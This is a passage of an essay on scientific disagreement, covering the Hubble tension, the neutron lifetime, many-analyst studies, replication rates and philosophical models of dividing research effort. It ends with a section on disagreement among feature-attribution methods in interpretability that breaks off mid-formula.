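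This is good evidence that no single kind of star causes the gap. It is weaker evidence against a fault in something most of the methods share, such as the geometric distances. The consensus may also not include everyone. Adam Riess, who leads SH0ES, is an author, but Wendy Freedman, who leads CCHP, is not.

### What a gap of 9% leaves standing

The conflict casts doubt on the exact expansion rate and possibly on the standard model. It doesn't affect the conclusion that the universe is expanding, which would be true at either rate. If the true rate lies between 67.24 and 73.50, both figures are within 10% of it, so someone who needs only that accuracy can use either. At most one of them can be right to within 1%.

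An older dispute about the same quantity was much larger. In the 1970s and 1980s, Allan Sandage and Gustav Tammann argued for a rate of about 50, while Gérard de Vaucouleurs argued for about 100. Measurements with the Hubble telescope largely settled that dispute in 2001 with a figure of 72 ± 8. Both of today's rival values fall within that range, so the lasting disagreement between them became visible only after astronomers had reduced their measurement errors.

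### The lifetime of the neutron

Physicists have a similar conflict over how long a neutron outside an atomic nucleus takes to decay, usually into a proton and two lighter particles. In the bottle method, they trap very slow neutrons and count how many are left after a given time. An experiment at Los Alamos in 2021 gave an average lifetime of about 877.8 seconds, with an error of less than half a second. In the beam method, they count the protons that appear as a beam of neutrons passes through a detector. An American experiment in 2013 gave 887.7 seconds, with an error of about 2.2 seconds. The gap is only 1.1%, but it is more than four times the combined error.

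The bottle method gives too short a lifetime if neutrons leak out, and the beam method gives too long a lifetime if its detector misses protons. Alternatively, about 1% of neutrons may decay without producing a proton. In that case the bottle figure would be right, and the beam experiment would have counted protons correctly but missed some decays. In 2024 physicists in Japan counted electrons from a neutron beam instead of protons, and got about 877 seconds with an error of about 4 seconds. Hidden decays should have made the electron count too low as well, so this result favours missed protons, but the error is too large to settle the matter. A free neutron lasts a little under 15 minutes on average whichever figure is right, but calculations of how much helium formed in the early universe need a more exact answer.

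## Many teams analysing the same data

The two neutron experiments differ in their equipment, their neutrons and how the physicists analyse their counts, and any of these differences could explain the conflicting results. Other researchers have isolated the effect of analysis by giving many teams the same data and the same question. In these many-analyst studies, the answers can differ only because the teams analysed the data differently.

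### Red cards in football

In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues asked 29 teams whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin than to those with light skin. A red card sends a player off for the rest of the match, and the referee often has to judge whether a foul was deliberate.

The data covered 2,053 men who played in the top divisions of England, France, Germany and Spain in the 2012–13 season, and the 3,147 referees they had met during their careers. For each pair of player and referee, the teams could see how many matches the two had shared and how many red cards the player had received. Two people who did not know the research question had rated the players' skin tone from photographs, on a five-point scale. Each team then had to make several choices:

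1. It had to decide what else to take into account. For example, 20 teams adjusted for the player's position, since defenders and forwards may commit different numbers of fouls. Altogether the teams used 21 different combinations of adjustments.
2. It had to deal with the fact that some referees are stricter than others and some players are rougher, so that red cards are not independent events. Five teams made no allowance for this.
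3. It had to choose a statistical model. Fifteen teams used logistic models, which are designed for yes-or-no outcomes, six used linear models, six used Poisson models, which are designed for counts, and two used something else.

Silberzahn and colleagues expressed all the answers as odds ratios, where 1 means that skin tone makes no difference. Suppose players with very light skin receive 10 red cards in every 1,000 matches. The median answer, 1.31, would then mean about 13 for players with very dark skin. The lowest, 0.89, would mean about 9, and the highest, 2.93, about 29.

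Twenty teams found a statistically significant association, meaning each team's range of plausible values lay entirely above 1. The other nine did not, and no team found a significant association in the opposite direction. The table shows eight of the 29 results.

| Type of analysis | Odds ratio | 95% range | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson regression | 2.93 | 0.11 to 78.66 | No |
| Tobit regression | 2.88 | 1.03 to 11.47 | Yes |
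| Logistic regression | 1.28 | 1.04 to 1.57 | Yes |
| Linear probability model | 1.28 | 0.77 to 2.13 | No |
| Rank correlation | 1.21 | 1.20 to 1.21 | Yes |
| Weighted least squares | 1.21 | 0.97 to 1.46 | No |
| Multilevel regression | 1.03 | 1.01 to 1.05 | Yes |
| Zero-inflated Poisson regression | 0.89 | 0.49 to 1.60 | No |

The teams agreed more than the spread from 0.89 to 2.93 suggests. Fifteen of the 29 estimates lie between 1.21 and 1.39, and 23 of the 29 ranges include the median of 1.31. The highest estimate has a range so wide that it rules out almost nothing.

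Counting significant results can also be misleading. Two teams in the table estimated 1.28 and two estimated 1.21, but in each pair only one result was significant. A non-significant result means that the analysis could not rule out a lack of association, not that it showed there was none, so the nine teams with such results don't strictly contradict the other 20.

Silberzahn and colleagues could explain little of the variation. The nine teams with the most statistical expertise had a somewhat higher median (1.39, against 1.30 for the rest), but their answers were about as scattered. Specialists rated how well each analysis dealt with likely statistical problems, and these ratings were almost unrelated to the results. The team leaders' opinions before they saw the data did not predict their results either.

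The teams did find one questionable choice, which was adjusting for the player's club and league. One team leader noticed that this might be why several of the teams that did so found nothing significant. The data covered only the club and league at the time of collection, while the red cards came from the player's whole career. The organisers asked the ten teams that had made these adjustments to repeat their analyses without them, and let each team decide which version to report.

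After the teams discussed all the results, their opinions converged. In a final survey, 78% of the analysts agreed that there was a positive association and that its cause was unknown.

### Brain scans

In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020) gave 70 teams brain scans taken while 108 people made risky decisions. The teams had to say whether the scans supported each of nine hypotheses about activity in particular parts of the brain.

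No two teams processed the scans in the same way, and how much they agreed varied by hypothesis. For three hypotheses, 94% of the teams found no significant activity. For another, 84% found significant activity, and for the other five, between 21% and 37% did. On average, 20% of the teams disagreed with the majority, so if each hypothesis has one right answer, the teams were right at most 80% of the time.

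Each of the 70 teams used its own method, yet the share that disagreed with the majority ranged from 6% to 37% depending on the hypothesis. No one could have predicted which hypotheses would divide the teams from knowing only that their methods differed. This is some of the best evidence that differences in methods are a poor predictor of how much answers will differ.

Before giving its yes-or-no answers, each team mapped how strongly every point in the brain responded. Many of these maps were similar, even among teams that gave opposite answers. *The Failure of Blobology* therefore suggests that the yes-or-no format was itself a source of the disagreement. It can't have been the only source, because the answers still varied about as much when Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues applied the same cut-off and the same definition of each brain region to all the maps.

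Teams with smoother maps, in which neighbouring points had more similar values, were more likely to report activity. Their choice of software and their correction for testing many points at once may also have affected whether they reported activity, but the evidence for these effects was less consistent.

Combining all the maps gave clearer results and supported four of the hypotheses, three of which most teams had rejected. On average, only about 43% of teams had given the answer that the combined maps supported. If the combined analysis is right, a majority vote would have been a poor guide, probably because many teams treated weak evidence of activity as a reason to answer "no".

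Researchers in the field also overestimated how many teams would report significant activity. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues ran markets in which researchers bet on the share of teams that would do so. Across the nine hypotheses, the actual share averaged about 28%. Researchers who had not analysed the data expected 69% on average, and those who had analysed it expected 60%.

### Immigration and support for social policies

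In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) asked 73 teams to test the claim that more immigration reduces public support for social policies such as state pensions and health care. The teams had survey answers from 31 countries, collected in up to five waves between 1985 and 2016, and figures for the number of immigrants in each country.

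The teams produced 1,253 estimates. Slightly more than half were not significantly different from zero, about a quarter showed that immigration reduced support, and 17% showed that it increased support. The teams also gave 89 overall verdicts, since some gave one for each of two measures of immigration. They rejected the claim in 54 verdicts, supported it in 23, and said in 12 that the data could not test it. At most 61% of the verdicts can therefore be right.

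Breznau and colleagues recorded 107 choices that at least three teams had made, including the statistical model, the countries covered and the way of measuring attitudes. The choices they could include in their best model explained only 2.6% of the variation in the estimates. The researchers' expertise and prior beliefs explained at most another 1.2%. About 95% remained unexplained, so knowing how a team had worked and who was on it would barely have helped to predict its estimates.

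A smaller share of the overall differences between teams, 82%, was unexplained. The teams also drew different conclusions from similar numbers. The share of a team's own estimates that supported its verdict explained only about a third of the variation in the verdicts.

### Finance and ecology

Menkveld and colleagues (2024), in *Nonstandard Errors*, gave 164 teams the same trading records for a European share-index future and asked them to test six hypotheses about how the market had changed. A standard error measures the uncertainty from having a limited sample. They use "nonstandard error" for the additional uncertainty from researchers' different choices. They found that it was substantial, but smaller among analyses that reviewers rated highly or that other people could reproduce, and that it shrank after the teams received feedback. However, Breznau and colleagues note that such measures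 of quality explained little of the variation.

In ecology and evolutionary biology, Gould and colleagues (2025) recruited 174 teams for *Same Data, Different Analysts*. One question was whether blue tit nestlings grow less when they have more siblings in the nest. On average they clearly did, although the estimates ranged from a large effect to almost none, and a few were in the opposite direction. The other question was whether grass cover affects the number of eucalyptus seedlings. The average effect was close to zero, but about a third of the estimates were statistically significant in one direction or the other, and a few were extreme. Neither a team's choice of variables nor the reviewers' ratings of its methods strongly predicted how far its estimate was from the average.

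### Vague questions

Some of the variation may be due to teams answering different questions. In *Has the Credibility of the Social Sciences Been Credibly Destroyed?*, Auspurg and Brüderl (2021) reanalysed the red card data and concluded that an unclear research question was the main reason for the spread. When they specified exactly what they wanted to estimate, the results fell within a narrow range.

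The football question has at least two meanings. It could be about whether dark-skinned players receive more red cards overall, or about whether referees treat them more harshly for the same behaviour. Suppose dark-skinned players more often play in positions that require hard tackling. A team studying the overall number shouldn't adjust for position, while a team studying unfair treatment should try to, so the two teams could report different numbers and both be right.

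The immigration study has a similar problem. *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight* (Engzell, 2023) points out that the teams could use several measures of immigration and six measures of support, covering areas as different as jobs, pensions and housing. People might come to care less about unemployment benefits without changing their minds about hospitals. Teams also submitted about 18 estimates each on average, and many of the differences were between estimates from the same team. Engzell adds that an earlier article on the same question had reported a similarly wide range of results.

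Breznau and Rinke (2023) answer in *Reply to Engzell* that they wanted to reproduce a common situation in the social sciences, in which researchers have a hypothesis and some data that seem suitable for testing it. They were not looking for the best possible test of the claim. This is a reasonable defence, and Engzell accepts that much published work is just as imprecise. If researchers often publish answers to vague questions, their readers face the full spread of results. But the spread does not show that researchers would disagree as much if their questions were precise.

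Engzell also observes that most of the estimates were close to zero. The title of a comment by Mathur, Covington and VanderWeele makes the same point, contrasting varying statistical significance with consistently small effects. In their *Reply to Mathur et al*, the study's organisers accept that they should have paid more attention to the size of the effects. The teams' results therefore suggest fairly consistently that immigration does not greatly reduce support for social policies. The teams disagreed mainly about whether it has a small effect, and in which direction.

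Vague hypotheses are a less convincing explanation for the teams' different results on the brain scans, because each hypothesis named a brain region and a feature of the task. However, the teams could still draw the boundaries of a region differently.

### Weak analyses and unusual data

Some analyses are also worse than others. For two of the hypotheses in the brain imaging study, seven teams produced maps that were almost the reverse of everyone else's. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues found that four of them had failed to separate the brain's response to a possible gain from its response to the task in general. A reader can discount such results without taking sides in a dispute between experts. Similarly, some teams in the immigration study changed their results after the organisers found mistakes in their code.

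But errors like these probably account for only part of the variation. In the football study, well-rated analyses disagreed about as much as poorly rated ones, and in the immigration study expertise made little difference. These comparisons would miss any mistakes that reviewers and analysts shared. Menkveld and colleagues did find less variation among better analyses, so quality may matter more in some fields than in others.

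Researchers also disagree about whether analysts' political views affect their results. The 2022 article on immigration found no significant link between the teams' attitudes and their estimates. In 2026 Borjas and Breznau used the same data to argue that ideology does influence findings. Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, reproduced their numbers but concluded that the effect depended on a coding error that had excluded 80 estimates from four teams. When they corrected the error, the effect was no longer significant. Breznau and Borjas, in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, reply that nothing in the criticism requires them to change their conclusions, so the two pairs still disagree about what the same data show.

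The five studies also cover only 19 questions in total, which were not chosen at random. Organisers have some reason to pick questions on which they expect analysts to differ, because a study in which everyone agreed would attract less interest. The results may therefore exaggerate how much answers vary in ordinary research.

Agreement can be higher when the data are better and the existing evidence is stronger. *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience* describes 38 analyses of data from another kind of brain imaging, which uses near-infrared light. In one of its two datasets, at least 80% of the groups agreed on five of the seven hypotheses. The groups tended to agree more on hypotheses that earlier research strongly supported. This could mean that different methods can detect the same strong effects, but some groups may also have adjusted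 their analyses until they got the result they expected.

### Do divided fields have less reliable results?

Many-analyst studies compare answers within one field. If disagreement about methods makes results unreliable, then fields with more disagreement should also have less reliable results than other fields. Testing this would require measuring both disagreement and reliability in each field.

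In *Investigating disagreement in the scientific literature*, Lamers, Boyack and colleagues measured disagreement by searching about four million articles published between 2000 and 2015 for sentences that cite other work and contain phrases such as "no consensus" or "controversy". Two people checked samples of these sentences, and the team kept only the search terms that picked out real disagreement at least 80% of the time.

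| Field | Share of citing sentences that signal disagreement |
|---|---|
| Social sciences and humanities | 0.61% |
| Biomedical and health sciences | 0.41% |
| Life and earth sciences | 0.29% |
| Physical sciences and engineering | 0.15% |
| Mathematics and computer science | 0.06% |

The rates are low partly because the search was designed to avoid false alarms, so it missed many disagreements. The ranking is more informative than the percentages, but it is also flawed. Political scientists study debates and conflicts, so some of their sentences about parliament look like scientific disagreement. The search also covered every kind of disagreement, including disputes about results and theories, so it does not measure how divided a field is about its methods.

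Levels of disagreement vary widely within each broad field. Leiden Madtrics' *A first step in quantifying disagreement across science* notes that palaeontologists disagree about as much as sociologists, and attributes this to the difficulty of working with geological records. If so, disagreement may partly result from how hard it is to get evidence.

### Consistent results in physics and psychology

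*How Hard Is Hard Science, How Soft Is Soft Science?* (Hedges, 1987) compared the consistency of results in particle physics with that in psychology and related fields. Hedges took groups of studies that had estimated the same quantity and compared the actual scatter of each group's results with the scatter expected from their stated errors. By this standard, physics was not much more consistent than psychology.

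Lamers and colleagues found about four times as much disagreement in the social sciences and humanities as in the physical sciences. Together, the two findings suggest that how often researchers say they disagree may be a poor guide to how often their results conflict. But the findings are hard to compare directly because they cover different periods and different parts of each field.

Hedges's measure also makes fields with large margins of error look more consistent. The two neutron lifetimes count as badly inconsistent, although they are only about 1% apart. Two psychology experiments could differ by 50% and still count as consistent if both had small samples. Physicists' results can therefore be much closer to the truth than psychologists' even when the two fields look equally consistent.

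### Replication projects

A more direct way to test results is to repeat the studies. *Isolating the sources of pipeline-variability in group-level task-fMRI results* summarises the best-known attempt, in which the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 experiments from three leading psychology journals. Of the original experiments, 97% had reported a positive result, but only 36% of the repeats did. *Predicting replicability* combines four large replication projects, including part of this psychology project, and reports that 49% of 103 findings replicated. The rate was 38% in the psychology project and around 60% in both the experimental economics and social science projects.

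More recent projects have found similar or lower replication rates. The Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative (2025) repeated biomedical laboratory experiments from Brazil, and between 15% and 45% of them replicated, depending on the definition of success. In 2026 the SCORE programme reported that about half of 164 papers in the social and behavioural sciences replicated.

Biomedical researchers signal less disagreement than social scientists, but the Brazilian biomedical experiments replicated no more often than the social science findings. This is only weak evidence against the bridge premise, because the Brazilian project covered a few laboratory methods in one country and the projects defined successful replication differently.

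No study appears to have measured both disagreement about methods and replication rates across a range of fields. Such a study would have to record how divided each field was over its methods before anyone attempted the replications, and use the same definition of success in every field. It would also need to allow for sample size, because small studies often fail to replicate regardless of any disagreement about methods. Researchers could include more articles by estimating replication rates from their text. *The hidden complexity of the simple world of basic experimental psychology* describes a machine-learning model, trained on 388 replication studies, that researchers used to estimate the rates for more than 14,000 articles in six subfields of psychology. Nobody seems to have compared estimates like these with a measure of disputes about methods.

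Replication is also an imperfect measure of reliability. People who repeat a study usually copy its methods, so a fault in those methods can produce the same false result twice, as happened with the mesosome. A true finding may also fail to replicate if the new sample is too small.

The failures in psychology show that a field can have unreliable results without an obvious dispute about methods. Many of these failures probably came from habits psychologists shared, such as using small samples and publishing mainly positive results. Critics of these habits were largely right, and their criticism increased disagreement about methods in psychology.

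### What scientists think disagreement shows

In 2017, for *Divergent Perspectives on Expert Disagreement*, Beebe, Baghramian and colleagues surveyed climate scientists, climate policy experts, astrophysicists who study cosmic rays (fast-moving particles from space), and students and graduates of two universities. In one question, they asked whether persistent disagreement may indicate that a field's tools or methods are not reliable enough. People answered on a scale from 1 (completely disagree) to 7 (completely agree).

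| Group | Average answer |
|---|---|
| Climate scientists | 3.1 |
| Climate policy experts | 3.5 |
| University students and graduates | 4.0 |
| Astrophysicists | 4.8 |

The astrophysicists were judging cosmic ray physics, and everyone else was judging climate science. The astrophysicists also reported more disagreement in their field than the climate scientists did, and were more likely to blame it on a shortage of the right data. For them, disagreement may well be a sign that current instruments can't settle the question. They were also more willing to lower their confidence when an equally well-informed colleague disagreed, and more inclined to say that disagreement is good for their field.

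Climate scientists had reasons to answer more cautiously. Their opponents often exaggerate disagreement about climate change for political purposes, and Beebe and colleagues suggest that American experts in particular may feel pressure to play it down. The climate scientists may also have had different disputes in mind. Atmospheric scientists reported more disagreement than ecologists did, perhaps because they were thinking about how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide and the ecologists about whether the planet is warming at all.

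The survey measured opinions about reliability, which may be wrong. Researchers who knew the field well bet on the brain imaging results and expected more than twice as many significant findings as the teams reported. The survey respondents also judged only whether disagreement may indicate unreliable methods, which is a weaker claim than the bridge premise. An astrophysicist could agree with the weaker claim and still trust most of the field's results.

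## Whether lasting disagreement helps a field find the truth

Several philosophers of science share the astrophysicists' view that disagreement can be good for a field. If researchers all used the method that looks best today, nobody would find out whether another method is better. A field that stays divided for a while may therefore end up with more reliable results than one that agrees at once, contrary to the bridge premise.

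### Dividing a field between two methods

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagines chemists who want to know the structure of a very important molecule. They can use X-ray photographs to rule out structures, or they can guess and build models. They all agree that X-rays are more likely to succeed, so they all use X-rays. But in Kitcher's story only model-building can reveal this structure, so they still haven't found it.

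Kitcher describes a method's prospects with a formula. If n people use a method, the chance that it solves the problem is

p(1 − e^(−kn)),

where p is the most that any number of people could achieve with it and k measures how quickly extra people help. Suppose there are ten chemists, p is 50% for X-rays and 30% for models, and k is 0.3. Each extra chemist then closes about 26% of the gap between the method's current chance and its ceiling. To keep the algebra simple, Kitcher assumes that the two methods never both succeed, so their chances add up.

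| Using X-rays | Building models | Chance that X-rays succeed | Chance that models succeed | Chance of a solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 47.5% | 0% | 47.5% |
| 8 | 2 | 45.5% | 13.5% | 59.0% |
| 7 | 3 | 43.9% | 17.8% | 61.7% |
| 6 | 4 | 41.7% | 21.0% | 62.7% |
| 5 | 5 | 38.8% | 23.3% | 62.1% |
| 0 | 10 | 0% | 28.5% | 28.5% |

The field is most likely to find the solution when four of the ten researchers use the method that everyone considers worse. A tenth X-ray chemist adds less than one percentage point to the chance of a solution, while the first model-builder adds almost eight.

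Kitcher points out that ambitious chemists might come close to this division, though chemists who each pick the most promising method will not reach it. Suppose the ambitious chemists all want a prize for the discovery, and everyone using the successful method is equally likely to win it. If all ten use X-rays, each has a 4.75% chance of the prize, while one who switched to building models would have a 7.8% chance. Chemists keep switching until seven use X-rays and three build models, when nobody can gain by switching and the chance of a solution is 61.7%.

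Dividing researchers between methods doesn't always help. If models could succeed at most 2% of the time, all ten chemists should use X-rays. Kitcher also considers methods that achieve little until enough people work on them. Splitting a small field between two such methods can leave both short of people. In a large field, a chemist who switches alone may achieve so little that nobody switches, although a laboratory director could solve this by moving a whole team.

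Kitcher uses continental drift as his historical example. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force could be strong enough to move the continents. Alexander du Toit and a few other geologists kept developing the theory anyway, and it turned out to be right. Kitcher is also glad that Joseph Priestley persisted with phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning things gave off, although that theory was wrong. Researchers can't know beforehand which of their stubborn colleagues will turn out to be right.

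Later models make Kitcher's result look less secure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agent-Based Modeling in the Philosophy of Science* (2023) describes simulations by Ryan Muldoon and Michael Weisberg in which scientists have limited knowledge of what their colleagues are doing or of how likely each project is to succeed. These scientists no longer divide their work in the best way.

A more important assumption in Kitcher's argument is that chemists can recognise the right answer when they get it. If they can't, dividing the field may leave them with two proposed structures for a molecule and no way to choose between them. A long dispute is often a sign that a field has no agreed way to check its answers, so Kitcher's argument is least helpful in some of the fields where disputes last longest.

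### Giving up on the better option too early

Kitcher's chemists neglect a method because it looks worse from the start. Kevin Zollman, a philosopher who simulates scientific communities, has studied how researchers might abandon the better of two options because of early bad luck. His best-known model works roughly as follows:

1. There are two treatments for a disease, and one works slightly more often. The researchers don't know which.
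2. Each researcher starts with an estimate of how often each treatment works and tests the one with the higher estimate.
3. The researchers share their results with their neighbours in a network. In a fully connected network everyone hears everything, while in a ring each person hears from only two others.
4. They update their estimates with all the results they have heard, and return to step 2.

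The community succeeds if everyone ends up using the better treatment. It can fail because researchers test only the treatment they favour. Once nobody favours a treatment, no new results can show that researchers were wrong about it.

A small example shows why sharing can make this worse. Suppose treatment A works 60% of the time and B works 50% of the time. Two doctors begin by estimating 50% for both treatments, as if they had already seen three successes in six trials of each. Both start with A and each try it ten times. If they pool their 20 results, their estimate for A has about a 13% chance of falling below 50%. Both would then switch to B, and they would never go back as long as B kept working about half the time. If each doctor sees only their own ten results, each has a 17% chance of switching, but the chance that both do is only about 3%. At least one of them will probably continue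 with A and can share the results with the other later.

Zollman's example is stomach ulcers. In 1954 a gastroenterologist named Palmer examined samples from more than 1,000 patients and concluded that no bacteria live in the human stomach, but he had used a stain that does not show the relevant bacteria well. Most researchers dropped the idea that bacteria cause ulcers and worked on stomach acid instead. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived the bacterial explanation around 1980 and later won a Nobel Prize for showing that it was right. If fewer people had read Palmer's study, or more had doubted it, someone might have found the bacteria sooner.

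This is an argument for temporary disagreement. Poorly connected communities learn more slowly, and Zollman found that they may never agree on the better option if their members are also very sure of their initial opinions. He says a field needs "transient diversity", meaning disagreement that lasts long enough to test every serious option and then ends. Wu and O'Connor (2022) likewise warn in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* that whatever keeps scientists exploring can also do harm by delaying agreement on a successful theory. So a dispute that has lasted for decades may no longer be useful, even if it was at first.

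### How far the models can be trusted

The philosopher Dunja Šešelja has warned against reading too much into results like Zollman's. Dellsén and Baghramian report that the advantage of poor communication appears in many models, but not in some that represent scientists' arguments for and against each theory. Šešelja concludes that only empirical studies can show which kind of model fits a given field.

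Even in Zollman's own model, the advantage appears only for hard problems. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these are problems where there are few researchers, each collects little evidence at a time, and the two options are almost equally good. The advantage can also disappear if researchers keep exploring for some other reason. For example, a fully connected community does better than a poorly connected one if its members are slow to give up their current theory, or sometimes get information about the option they are not using.

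These conditions may well hold in many lasting disputes, since researchers would probably settle an easy question quickly. But an outsider usually can't measure the conditions, and there is little direct evidence to use instead. According to the HPS Podcast's introduction to an episode with the philosopher Haixin Dang, researchers have not thoroughly studied which kinds of disagreement help science most.

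### Working on a method without believing in it

Some philosophers have used simulations to defend steadfastness, arguing that communities with steadfast members find the truth more often. Šešelja objects that these simulations at most support continuing to work on a theory, not continuing to believe it.

In *The Mix Matters*, Justin, Šešelja and colleagues tested the difference with a model in which researchers use separate rules to choose what to believe and what to test. Groups of 3 to 12 researchers compared two options that worked 50.1% and 50% of the time. In some groups, members averaged their opinions with everyone else's after each round, while in others they used only the shared results.

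When researchers always tested the option they thought better, groups that ignored opinions found the right answer more often than groups that averaged them. Members of the averaging groups soon all favoured the same option, so nobody tested the other. But this advantage disappeared when researchers had a 0.5% chance in each round of testing the option they thought worse. Justin and colleagues also had researchers switch only after the other option had looked better for 50 rounds. Under this rule, groups of ten succeeded 95.7% of the time if they ignored opinions and 93.1% if they averaged them.

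In this model, a community benefits mainly because someone keeps testing the unpopular option, and it matters much less whether anyone believes in it. Similarly, the philosopher Will Fleisher has argued that a scientist can suspend judgment about a hypothesis because a peer disagrees and still keep gathering evidence for it. Kitcher also considered this distinction between believing a theory and working on it, but thought it left a puzzle, because a scientist who wants true beliefs for herself seems to have no reason to work on a theory that is probably false. Her choice makes sense only if she cares about what the whole community eventually learns, or wants the prize.

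This makes a public dispute a poor guide to what scientists believe. In the numerical example, three of the ten chemists build models, and they might defend model-building in every grant application and at every conference. An outsider who counted the camps, as Brennan counts theories of consciousness, would be counting the projects chemists work on. She would see a field split seven to three, although all ten agree that X-rays are more promising.

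Published conclusions can mislead in the same way. Dang and the philosopher Liam Kofi Bright argue that it is acceptable for scientists to publish conclusions they do not believe, because science as a whole works better if people can put forward ideas before they are convinced of them. If authors need not believe their own papers, even a field in which every paper supports the same theory may contain many private doubters. A reader who takes a single paper as its author's considered opinion may be giving it too much weight.

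Carlos Santana argues that relying on stubborn scientists to keep a field diverse has drawbacks. Colleagues may mistake these scientists' public support for a theory for belief in it, and the scientists may struggle to separate the two themselves. Santana hoped to find a source of diversity with fewer drawbacks, so he built a model in which scientists talk mainly to a select group of colleagues. He expected this to work as well as stubbornness, but communities with stubborn members were more likely to find the correct theory within the time allowed. The model largely leaves out the drawbacks that worry him, because a simulation can separate an agent's beliefs from its public support more easily than a person can.

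### What a field gains from agreeing

Thomas Kuhn made the best-known case for agreement in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). He argued that most scientific work takes place within a paradigm, a shared set of theories, methods and model solutions. Scientists who share a paradigm do not have to defend their starting points in every paper, so they can study narrow problems in great detail and build on each other's results. Before Newton, people who studied light belonged to rival schools, and each writer had to start again from the foundations.

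In current science too, when scientists agree on a theory, they use it as a background assumption in testing other theories, as Dellsén notes in *Disagreement and Consensus in Science*. For example, astronomers could not use exploding stars to measure the expansion of the universe if they did not broadly agree about the nearer distances in the distance ladder. If researchers disputed all of their field's methods at once, they would have nothing to test any of them with.

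Kuhn also saw a need for disagreement. In later work he argued that scientists share values such as accuracy, simplicity and scope but weigh them differently, so reasonable people can back different theories while the evidence is still coming in. Kitcher credits him with raising the problem of how a field should divide its efforts. The two positions are compatible if researchers agree on enough to test their disagreements.

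Disagreement can also be fake. In the second half of the twentieth century, tobacco companies encouraged doubt about the dangers of smoking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a model of this strategy by James Weatherall, Cailin O'Connor and Justin Bruner, in which honest scientists study a question and policymakers learn the results secondhand. A company can mislead the policymakers without falsifying anything, by publicising only the real studies that favour it or by paying for many studies and publishing only the convenient ones. Journalists who try to be fair can make this worse. If 70 of 100 studies find that a product is harmful and 30 do not, a report that describes ten from each side will make the evidence look balanced.

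A company may be able to shift a whole field without changing any scientist's conclusions. In a model by Bennett Holman and Bruner, it can do this by helping researchers who already favour its position to have successful careers. In their earlier model, doctors could protect themselves from a permanently biased source by communicating more with each other. This conflicts with the simplest lesson of Zollman's model, that less communication can help. Less communication preserves honest differences of opinion, but it also gives people fewer results to compare with a company's claims.

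### Dissent as evidence of independence

Finnur Dellsén argues that some disagreement can make experts more credible to outsiders. Dellsén notes that scientists make mistakes when they assess theories, and that they feel pressure to conform. If everyone in a field accepts a theory, some may just be following the rest. The presence of a few dissenters suggests that people in the field can say what they think.

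Suppose an outsider is 50% confident in a theory and knows that 20 experts have judged it. She considers two possibilities equally likely: the experts judge independently and are each right 90% of the time, or they all copy a leader who is right 70% of the time. If all 20 accept the theory, copying is the more likely explanation, because independent experts would be unanimous only about 12% of the time. She should then be about 73% confident in the theory. If 18 accept it and two reject it, they can't all be copying, so she can be almost certain that the theory is true.

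The effect is this large because of the extreme assumption that experts copy completely or not at all. Experts who judge for themselves may still share a fault, and then agreement among 18 out of 20 would be much weaker evidence. The argument also requires the dissent to be genuine. If a company paid two of the copying experts to object, the outsider would mistake their objections for evidence of independence and trust the other 18 too much.

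Dellsén (2018), in *When Expert Disagreement Supports the Consensus*, makes the related argument that experts who disagree about some questions deserve more trust on the questions where they agree. People often say that such experts deserve less. Climate scientists, for example, have argued for years about how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide. This suggests that they do not agree with each other out of habit, which gives outsiders more reason to trust them when they agree that the planet is warming.

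This is a good reply to the suspicion that experts merely conform, but it hardly addresses errors they share for other reasons. Biologists spent years trying to work out what the mesosome did, and although they had many open questions about it, most of them wrongly agreed that it existed.

### Reliable later or reliable now

A dispute about methods can make a field less reliable while it lasts but more reliable in the long run. Suppose a field's usual method gives true answers 80% of the time, and half of its researchers switch to a new method that is right only 60% of the time at first. The field's average accuracy falls to 70%. Ten years later the new method is right 95% of the time, and everyone adopts it. The researchers were right to develop the new method, but people who relied on a typical result in the early years were more likely to be misled because of it.

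Kitcher and Zollman argue about what a field eventually learns, so their arguments give an outsider little reason to trust a disputed result today. Dellsén does address present trust, but only in what most experts accept. In the 1960s a Greek doctor, John Lykoudis, was treating ulcer patients with antibiotics, apparently with success. He could not get his results published, and the authorities fined him. It was good for medicine that somebody was still trying the treatment, but most ulcer patients at the time went to doctors who thought acid was the cause.

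## The dispute over interpretability

When a neural network rejects a loan application, the bank may want to know which facts about the applicant counted most. Interpretability researchers have built many methods to find this out, but these often give different results for the same decision.

### Scoring the inputs

Feature-attribution methods give each input a number for how much it contributed to an output. The numbers depend on how a method defines a contribution. Suppose a model gives an applicant 2 points for each year in their current job and 1 point for each $1,000 of savings. An applicant with 1 year and $10,000 gets 12 points, while the average applicant, with 5 years and $11,000, gets 21. Three common methods would explain the 12 points as follows.

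| Method | What it measures | Years in job | Savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How much the score rises if the input rises by one unit | 2 | 1 |
| Gradient × Input | The gradient multiplied by the input's value | 2 | 10 |
| SHAP, with the average applicant as reference | How far the input moves the score from the average applicant's | −8 | −1 |

Gradient ranks the job above savings, Gradient × Input ranks savings above the job, and SHAP ranks the job higher but counts it against the applicant. All three results are correct. Gradient shows which factor would raise the score fastest, Gradient × Input shows where the 12 points came from, and SHAP shows why the applicant scored below average.

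Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, measured how often such conflicts arise with realistic models. They first interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. They then compared six methods on four datasets. Two of these, LIME and KernelSHAP (a version of SHAP), change the inputs and record what happens to the output. The other four, Gradient, Gradient × Input, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, start from the gradient.

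Krishna and colleagues used six measures of agreement. The simplest compares the k inputs that each method ranks highest:

feature agreement = (number of inputs on both lists) / k.

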